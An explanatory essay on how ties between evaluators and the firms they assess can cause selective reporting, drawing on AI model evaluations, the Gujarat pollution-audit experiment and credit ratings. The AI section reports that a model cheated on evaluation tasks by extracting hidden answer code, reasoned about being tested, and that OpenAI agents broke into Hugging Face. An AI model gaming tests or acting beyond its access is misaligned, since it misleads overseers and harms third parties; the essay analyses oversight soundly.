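# Selective reporting by external evaluators with ties to the AI developers they assess

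## How a problem reaches a published report, and where it can be lost

In February and March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with such companies, and that in some cases it had left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment. Readers cannot tell whether METR would have left out the same claims about a company it did not rely on.

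An external evaluator is a person or body that assesses an organisation from outside and reports the result. Examples include financial auditors, credit rating agencies, factory inspectors, election observers, and outsiders who test AI models or examine how an AI company guards against accidents. Many of them depend on the company or government they assess (the assessed party) for fees, entry to the building or future contracts. This dependence may lead them to report fewer problems. But a report can list few problems for several reasons, only some of them related to dependence, so it helps to know where in an evaluation a problem can be lost.

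### Who evaluates AI models, and how

Nonprofits, companies and government institutes all evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture. Governments work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members. Developers use a mixture of these evaluators. OpenAI, for example, named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

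In an ordinary evaluation, external evaluators test a model, usually before its release, through an API (a connection that lets a program send the model prompts and collect its answers). They pose questions or set up scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure what a model can do in areas like hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and answers to a questionnaire.

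*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded evaluation as one in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the developer's offices. It dates the first one to March 2026, when a single METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators this kind of access. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce describes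 a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Ties

A tie is anything of value that an evaluator gets or hopes to get from the assessed party. The simplest tie is a fee. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Other business can matter more than the fee. The two companies had already formed a joint business group the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's model, Claude (Accenture and Anthropic, 2025).

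Some ties involve no payment. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. Access is also a tie, and probably the hardest for an AI evaluator to replace, because only the developer can let anyone test an unreleased model. Other ties include owning shares in the developer and hoping to work there. A tie gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient but does not show that the evaluator has been lenient.

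### Six stages from problem to report

A problem inside a developer reaches the public through six stages and can be lost at any of them. The stages are the choice of evaluator, the agreement on scope and access, observation, the judgement of severity, the developer's review of the draft, and publication.

In AI, developers mostly choose who evaluates their models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for one. A developer that wants to avoid bad findings can pick a lenient evaluator, or one whose expertise is far from the model's weaknesses, so that nobody looks for the problem. Evaluators can also evaluate a model on their own initiative, but only after its release. Of the fifteen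 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve are labeled "Partnership". The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

Next the two sides agree on what the evaluator will examine and what it may see. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to, so each developer and evaluator must negotiate their own terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo's evaluators talk to. Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI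 has approved beforehand. (The article is hostile, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators announced these terms themselves.) Each limit may have a good reason, but if staff are ignoring alarms from the monitoring system, an evaluator who never meets those staff is unlikely to hear of it. The scope of an assessment can also exclude a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the purpose of outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, so a problem about which the developer has made no claim may fall outside them.

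Once evaluators have access, they still have to notice the problem. Time may run out, or the tests may miss the situation in which the model misbehaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that it is difficult to get results that reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. The model may also recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. Ties to the developer can matter at this stage even if nobody suppresses a finding, because an evaluator who would rather not find a problem can run fewer tests or leave an odd result unexplained.

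Evaluators have to interpret their observations before reporting them as findings, and the interpretation can change the result greatly. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating as failure, its standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. An evaluator could have published only the lowest or only the highest without saying anything false, although the two differ by a factor of more than twenty. Evaluators also decide at this stage whether a finding is minor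 or too weak to include. The unflattering claims in METR's pilot were dropped because of a judgement of this kind.

The developer then reviews the draft. Review lets it correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, and the contract determines what else it can do. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusion as a result. It also reported that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A developer can redact a problem outright, removing it before publication, or remove only the evidence, leaving the evaluator with a claim too poorly supported to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which rule out redactions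 made simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Publication is the last stage. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of possible outcomes: no word that a review took place, a bare statement that it did, a summary, or a detailed report. In METR's pilot, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public ever knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" of Goodfire's work at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish. In other cases the developer publishes the findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it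 reports outside testers' findings in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models, "where possible and relevant". A warning delayed until after a model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it.

An evaluator may also drop a doubtful claim while writing because it expects a long argument over it at review, and the published report will then show no redaction. METR acknowledged something close to this when it said it kept a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

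### What counts as selective reporting

Selective reporting means leaving out, softening or delaying findings depending on whom they would displease. Every evaluator leaves things out, so showing that reporting was selective requires showing that the same evaluator, with the same evidence, would have handled the finding differently if it had embarrassed someone to whom the evaluator owed nothing. The evaluator need not intend the difference or even notice it.

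METR's omitted claims show how hard this is to apply. Dropping a claim that is not solidly defensible is good practice. The omission would be selective if METR had published equally weak but flattering claims, or would have published the same claims about a company it did not work with. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers cannot check either possibility from its account.

Fraud, honest error, lack of access and legitimate confidentiality can also leave a similar gap or a false statement in a report. Fraud means inventing evidence, as when a tester records a pass for a test he never ran. Honest errors are made without regard to who benefits. For example, the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that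 the output of these agents was often wrong or missing key details. Lack of access means that the evaluator never had the chance to see the problem. Someone who tests a model over an API, for instance, cannot know whether anyone at the company reads its alarms. Legitimate confidentiality means withholding details that someone could use to do harm. A paper by Canada's AI safety institute, summarised by its British counterpart, UK AISI, argues for maximum transparency but still allows evaluators to withhold test material on chemical or biological hazards.

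In practice these categories overlap. An evaluator may lack access because it did not want to annoy the developer by asking for more. Confidentiality is the most awkward case. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a risk. One partial check is whether the rule for withholding information depends on how sensitive the information is or on the result of the evaluation. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels by sensitivity. An evaluator that applies such a rule evenly withholds the same technical detail whether the developer passed or failed.

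### The reporting identity

A simple equation keeps the possible causes of a short list of problems apart:

**problems reported = problems existing × detection rate × disclosure rate**

The detection rate is the share of existing problems that an evaluator finds. The disclosure rate is the share of those found that the evaluator reports to the intended audience. If the reported problems are real, their number equals, by definition, the number of existing problems multiplied by both rates. This doesn't explain any particular count, but it shows why readers can learn little from a published count alone. A report may list three problems because the developer was careful, because the evaluator missed most of the problems, or because the evaluator found many more and withheld them.

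The choice of evaluator, the terms of access and the work of observation mainly affect the detection rate. Selective reporting lowers the disclosure rate, which depends mainly on severity judgements, review and publication. An evaluator that prepares a private report for each company before writing the public one, as METR did in its pilot, can have a high disclosure rate to the developer and a lower one to everyone else.

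A tie can raise the share of problems an evaluator finds while lowering the share it reports. Developers have good reason to show more to people they trust, so a friendly evaluator may see systems that an outsider would not. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found vulnerabilities in a monitoring system that nobody could have tested in the same way over an API. If better access lets an evaluator find three problems in five instead of one in five, the public hears of more problems even when the evaluator reports only half of what it finds. This is a serious argument for friendly evaluators, and METR defended its arrangement with OpenAI on similar grounds. It called the evaluation an excellent step forward and welcomed the chance to try out methods without the friction of formal oversight, but warned the public not to rely on it as robust accountability.

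The equation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it counts every problem equally. If the unreported findings would have stopped a release, reporting more small faults does little to make up for leaving them out. Evaluators also do not always have to give up candour to get access. METR reported that its pilot brought both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier engagements had.

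Private disclosure can also reduce the number of problems, because developers may fix what evaluators report to them. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which evaluators test, developers fix and evaluators test again before the decision on release. But when evaluators report problems only to the developer, the public never learns how often such problems arise or how many of them the developer would have missed on its own.

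## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly chose which factories would keep selecting their own auditors and which would be assigned one. To check the auditors' reports, they compared them with independent engineers' measurements of the same pollution.

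### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor knows or suspects that a factory exceeds the pollution limit. If he reports this, the factory will probably hire someone else next year. If he reports that the factory is clean he keeps the client, but the regulator may find out. Counting only money, a false clean report pays when

**future fees it protects > chance of exposure × penalty**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client's future business is worth 50,000 rupees to the auditor and exposure would cost him a licence worth 600,000. A lie then costs him 30,000 rupees on average if the chance of exposure is 5%, and 120,000 if it is 20%. Lying to keep the business is profitable only if the chance is below about 8%, where the average loss equals the 50,000 rupees he protects.

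A severe penalty does little to deter false reports if they are rarely exposed. At a 1% chance of exposure, an auditor's licence would have to be worth more than five million rupees before honest reporting became more profitable. Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory reduces the gain from lying. The auditor then can't protect future fees by filing a clean report, so even a small risk of exposure should deter a lie, provided the factory doesn't bribe the auditor.

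The explanation so far assumes that auditors weigh the benefits and risks of misreporting, but they may not. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this fully explained misreporting, changing auditors' incentives would change their reports very little.

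### The ordinary market

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had failed to enforce pollution limits through its inspections. Every year, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

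The safeguards were strong on paper. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But the board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and mostly reviewed them as a formality. In terms of the inequality, an auditor who filed a false report risked a heavy penalty but had little chance of being exposed.

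The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants in the ordinary system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. At those prices, many auditors must have been skipping measurements and filling in the numbers some other way. A false report kept the client and also saved the cost of the work, so that saving belongs with the future fees on the left side of the inequality.

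Plants had good reason to want clean reports. Although the board lacked reliable information, it had ample powers, and in the year before the study it had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten plants in the sample.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 633 small and medium-sized plants that seemed to fall under the audit rules and randomly assigned half of those in each region to a reformed audit system. After collecting more detailed information, they removed the plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria in both groups. This left 233 plants in the reformed system and 240 in the ordinary one. The groups remained similar on nearly everything the researchers recorded, although removing plants after random assignment can unbalance an experiment.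 One exception was bag filters, which clean chimney gas: 24% of plants in the reformed system had one, compared with 34% in the ordinary system.

The reform ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant | Random assignment by the researchers |
| Source of pay | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
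| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | None until a single round late in the second year | 20% of readings, throughout both years |

Because auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The higher fee covered the cost of the audit and left a modest margin. It may also have given auditors more to lose if the board struck them off. In both years, more auditors applied than the researchers could use.

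A back-check is a second, independent measurement made to test the first. In this experiment, staff from engineering colleges visited the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for these clients. Auditors knew they might be checked but not when. In the first year the researchers set no punishment for inaccuracy, though auditors may have expected to lose the work if they were caught.

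In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They measured accuracy by the gap between each auditor's readings and the back-checks, scaled to make different pollutants comparable and averaged over water and air. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

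### How back-checks exposed false readings

One mismatch between an audit and a back-check doesn't prove misreporting, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But this variation should put the audit reading above the back-check about as often as below it, so a gap in the same direction across many plants needs another explanation. To look for such a gap in the ordinary system, the researchers sent the same colleges to back-check a sample of its plants late in the second year. They didn't warn the auditors, pass the results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay.

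The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Clustering just below a limit is a common warning sign of misreporting, but it can arise honestly. Cleaning up costs money, so plants may aim to pass by a small margin. Or industry may have persuaded the regulator to set the limit where most plants could just meet it. In either case, the real emissions would cluster too. Ruling out these explanations required a second set of measurements, the back-checks, which showed no such clustering.

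The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who only wanted to flatter a plant would have no reason to overstate its pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that properly measuring a very low value cost more than writing down a number slightly under the limit, regardless of the true level. Much of the misreporting was therefore probably fraud rather than the withholding of known findings, since an auditor who never took a sample had no finding to withhold. The experiment cannot show how often auditors altered a measured violation and how often they never measured at all.

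Across all pollutants, 56% of back-checks in the ordinary system met the limit. Audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The researchers treat this gap as the rate of false reports of compliance. Some of the gap could be no fault of the auditors, because plants knew the audit date in advance and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Advance notice would not explain why so many readings fell in the same narrow band, or how auditors could afford to take them at the going price for an audit.

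### Effects on the reports and on the pollution

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The standard error was 3.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. The estimate accounts for any change in the plants' real emissions because it compares the gap between audits and back-checks across the two groups. The effect was about twice as large for air pollutants (35 points) as for water pollutants (17 points).

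False reporting continued in the reformed system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Auditors in the ordinary system reported pollution levels that were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the reform removed about 70% of that gap.

Around three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and a plant could conceal more by filing nothing than by filing a false report. The two groups failed to file at similar rates, and false reports of compliance still fell by 19 percentage points when the data were reweighted to account for the missing plants. However, Duflo and colleagues found hints that the dirtiest plants in the ordinary system were among those that filed nothing.

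Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the change in reporting. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (standard error 0.10), with a 95% interval from almost no effect to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, states that the plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, but the paper found no statistically significant fall in air pollutants alone.

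The share of readings that met the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. The way the board punished violations explains why. It sent plants a closure warning or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when they were at up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when they were above ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment. Those were the plants that cleaned up, and they could cut their emissions a great deal and still be over the limit.

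### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part in its own group of plants. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of the package's overall effect but can't separate the effects of its parts, including the one that matters most here, the source of the fee.

The researchers also had theoretical reasons for keeping the parts of the reform together. An auditor whom the plant can still replace gains from a reputation for leniency even if a central pool pays him, and back-checks give him only a weak reason to resist. If he were paid more but not checked, he could pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. And if he were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, he would still skip samples. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test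 them.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, which helps to narrow down why the reform worked. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system (standard error 2.2). When the comparison was not restricted to the same firm, the difference was 15 points. So the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Nor did it work by giving auditors more money to do careful work everywhere, because that would have improved their reports on both kinds of plant.

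This is the most useful result for judging evaluators in other fields, because it shows that a good record under one arrangement is weak evidence of how the same firm will report under another. It also counts against the idea that bias is too deeply rooted for incentives to change, though random assignment weakened the relationship with the client as well as the incentive. However, a firm could employ several teams, so the comparison may not be of the same individuals. The difference within firms was also smaller, and not significant at conventional levels, when measured by the gap between audits and back-checks, for which there were far fewer readings (0.15 standard deviations, standard error 0.10).

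The researchers conclude that one part of the reform, a bonus for accuracy, made auditors more truthful. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system fell from season to season, presumably because plants were cleaning up. When pay began to depend on accuracy at the start of the second year, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09), while reports in the ordinary system stayed flat. The researchers attribute the rise to the bonus because plants are unlikely to have become dirtier so suddenly.

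However, the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and other things changed at the same time. They had shown each auditor how the accuracy formula scored his first-year readings. Knowing how closely he was being watched may have mattered as much as the money. They also reassigned the auditors, and more firms took part than in the first year.

When the colleges began back-checking plants in the ordinary system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked became more accurate at their other plants in that system, even though their fees and their way of getting clients had not changed. The most likely explanation is that they now thought they might be caught. If so, raising the chance of exposure works to some extent even while the plant still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

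The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries, and that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Auditing was also unusually poor before the experiment, when regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A similar reform would have less to correct among evaluators who mostly do the work and err only in how they present it.

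### Whether the reform lasted

The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed approval from the High Court, which had set up the audits. That came in January 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price.

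The board adopted some of the reforms, but not the back-checks. 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which helped to fund the study, initially announced that the new rules would have auditors' work double-checked for accuracy. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board's officials were still only reading the audit reports, and that nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official said that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the back-checks were left out because of a shortage of money and staff, or resistance from the existing auditors.

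An official at a desk can spot a missing page but not a plausible number that somebody made up. Random assignment removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but he still has a reason to skip the work, because he gets the same fee either way and is again unlikely to be caught. The inequality implies that auditors in the surviving system could go on inventing readings even with nothing to gain from the plant.

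In 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits public bodies, published a report on air pollution in Gujarat. One chapter, *Other important issues*, examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. Air readings in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections or from monitoring devices installed at the plants. Only six reports calculated the total amount of pollution emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. None of the reports were available to the public. The CAG concluded that the scheme was not achieving its purpose.

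This does not prove that false reports of compliance returned to their old level. The chapter does not report how large the mismatches were or whether they favoured the plants. It covered power stations, refineries and other big units, while the experiment had mostly covered small and medium-sized textile plants. Someone would have to repeat the back-checks to settle the question.

Few others have copied even the parts of the scheme that Gujarat kept. 3ie found that regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh had considered versions of it but had adopted none as of 2019. In 2025 India's national government issued rules for private environmental auditors, and accounts differ on how closely these follow the Gujarat model. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment and a ban on auditing any project in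 which the auditor has a financial or professional interest. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi, a legal research group, told Mongabay-India that the agency in charge of the auditors would itself have to be independent, or it could give in to pressure from industry or government. The government has since put the National Productivity Council in charge of them. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* reports that the council comes under the department that promotes industry, and that its president is the minister of commerce and industry.

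## Competition for clients, other business and reputation

The Gujarat reform changed how auditors were paid, how their work was checked and how they got clients, all at the same time. Studies of credit ratings, vehicle inspections and company audits offer narrower comparisons, in which the main difference was who paid the fee, the number of rivals or the amount of consulting work.

An evaluator that depends on client fees has an incentive to be lenient, because clients can leave for a more lenient rival. Clients may also buy other services from the evaluator, such as consulting or repairs, which makes them more valuable to keep. But a reputation for leniency may damage the evaluator's credibility and drive away clients who need a report that others believe.

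All three fit into a version of the inequality for the Gujarat auditor. Leniency towards one client pays when

**chance that a strict report loses the client × client's share of future income > chance of exposure × share of income that exposure would destroy**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client provides 2% of an evaluator's income and has a 50% chance of leaving after a strict report. Strictness then costs the evaluator 1% of its income on average. If leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would destroy half the evaluator's income, leniency costs 2.5% on average, so strictness is the better financial choice. Now suppose the client also buys consulting worth twice as much as the evaluation. The client then provides nearly 6% of the evaluator's income, so strictness costs almost 3% and leniency becomes the better financial choice. In either case, an evaluator with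 no rivals risks little by being strict, because the client has no other evaluator to hire.

### The reputation argument

Rating agencies have long answered complaints about their fees by pointing to their reputations. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite a former executive of Moody's who described the company's track record as its "bread and butter". The argument has five premises:

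1. The people who rely on an evaluator's reports want them to be accurate.
2. Sooner or later, these people find out when a report was too lenient.
3. They then give less weight to the evaluator's other reports.
4. Clients pay for a report because others believe it, so they pay a discredited evaluator less or stop using it.
5. The evaluator loses more income this way than it gains by pleasing a client.

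If all five conditions hold, an evaluator can take money from the companies it assesses and still report honestly out of self-interest, but each condition can fail.

People who rely on a report may want a good grade more than an accurate one. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds that a recognised agency rates as "investment grade", meaning fairly safe. A fund that wants to buy a riskier bond with a higher return gains from a generous rating. Becker and Milbourn also point out that investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded. Making investors pay for ratings therefore does not remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that a paying investor's position in a company can bias the rating, although the bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated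 investors.

Exposure of lenient ratings may also be rare or slow. Companies seldom default, and many bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they fall due. A single default proves little, because an accurate rating allows for some defaults, so investors have to compare many ratings with their outcomes before they can tell whether an agency was lenient or unlucky.

An evaluator with a few large clients has less reason to protect its reputation by being strict than one with many small clients. If an evaluator has four equal clients, each of which would certainly leave after a strict report, leniency towards one of them is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%, even if exposure would destroy the whole business. With a hundred equal clients, the threshold falls to 1%.

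Economists disagree about whether competition makes evaluators more honest. Becker and Milbourn describe models in which a bad reputation does an evaluator little harm unless its clients can go elsewhere, so competition encourages honesty. In other models, evaluators stay honest to protect large future profits, and competition weakens that incentive by reducing those profits. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

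### Credit ratings: who pays

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the two agencies rated many of the same bonds.

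Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, tested whether the source of the fee mattered by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's rules out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose only because bonds had become safer, which should have raised both agencies' ratings.

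The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues (2011) estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general loosening of standards should have raised ratings for the other bonds too.

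However, a company may give confidential information to an agency it pays but not to an outsider, and some of that information may justify a higher rating. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits at the companies they rated. The paper reinterprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

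Both explanations may be partly right. Pure flattery should have made the ratings worse at predicting default, so the improvement is evidence for the information explanation. But a rating can be better informed and still a little too generous. The pattern across bonds also doesn't show which explanation is right, because the issuers that paid the highest fees may also have had the most private information to share. The same difficulty arises with AI evaluators who get better access by staying on good terms with a developer.

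### Credit ratings: a new competitor

Becker and Milbourn studied how the ratings of Moody's and S&P changed as a smaller agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of the study period (1995 to 2006), its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. This variation let the researchers compare industries where competition had increased a lot with those where it had increased little, while allowing for permanent differences between industries and trends that affected all of them.

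The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a single step, for example from A− to A. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its accounts, the estimate fell to about one company in nine and was only weakly statistically significant. The effect was smaller for individual bonds, equivalent to about one bond in seventeen moving up a step.

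Ratings also became less informative: they explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds, and S&P's company ratings predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as the others to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This is more worrying than the rise in ratings because investors could correct for a uniform rise by reading every grade as slightly worse, but they cannot correct for grades that distinguish less well between safe and risky companies.

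In the industries where Fitch grew fastest, figures from companies' accounts did not become worse at predicting default. They should have if defaults there were becoming harder to predict for reasons unrelated to Fitch. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. These checks make a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out, because Fitch's growth did not vary at random across industries.

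Companies could not escape a strict agency's rating by dropping the agency, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but could not remove the other two. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably worked by shrinking the future profits that a good reputation would have protected. Issuers have more power over ratings of complex products such as bundles of mortgages, because the agencies cannot rate these from public information and an issuer can avoid a rating by withholding the data. AI developers have similar power over anyone who wants to test an unreleased model.

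Later research on competition between rating agencies is divided. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's market share, and the American evidence remains ambiguous. Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and their colleagues studied a broad set of countries and found that the global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power, according to HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023). But *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings, found a weaker tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurers which found that the arrival of a second agency improved the ratings.

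They also cite evidence that competition reduces bias among analysts who recommend shares. Two differences may explain the contrast with bond ratings. The investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly, and analysts make short-term forecasts, whose errors soon become visible. The reputation argument is therefore stronger in that market.

### Vehicle inspections

Most drivers who take a car for an emissions test want it to pass. The harm from a false pass falls on everyone who breathes the air, and no investor or other buyer studies the certificate to decide whether to trust the inspector. Concern for reputation therefore places almost no restraint on inspectors, apart from the risk that the authorities will catch them.

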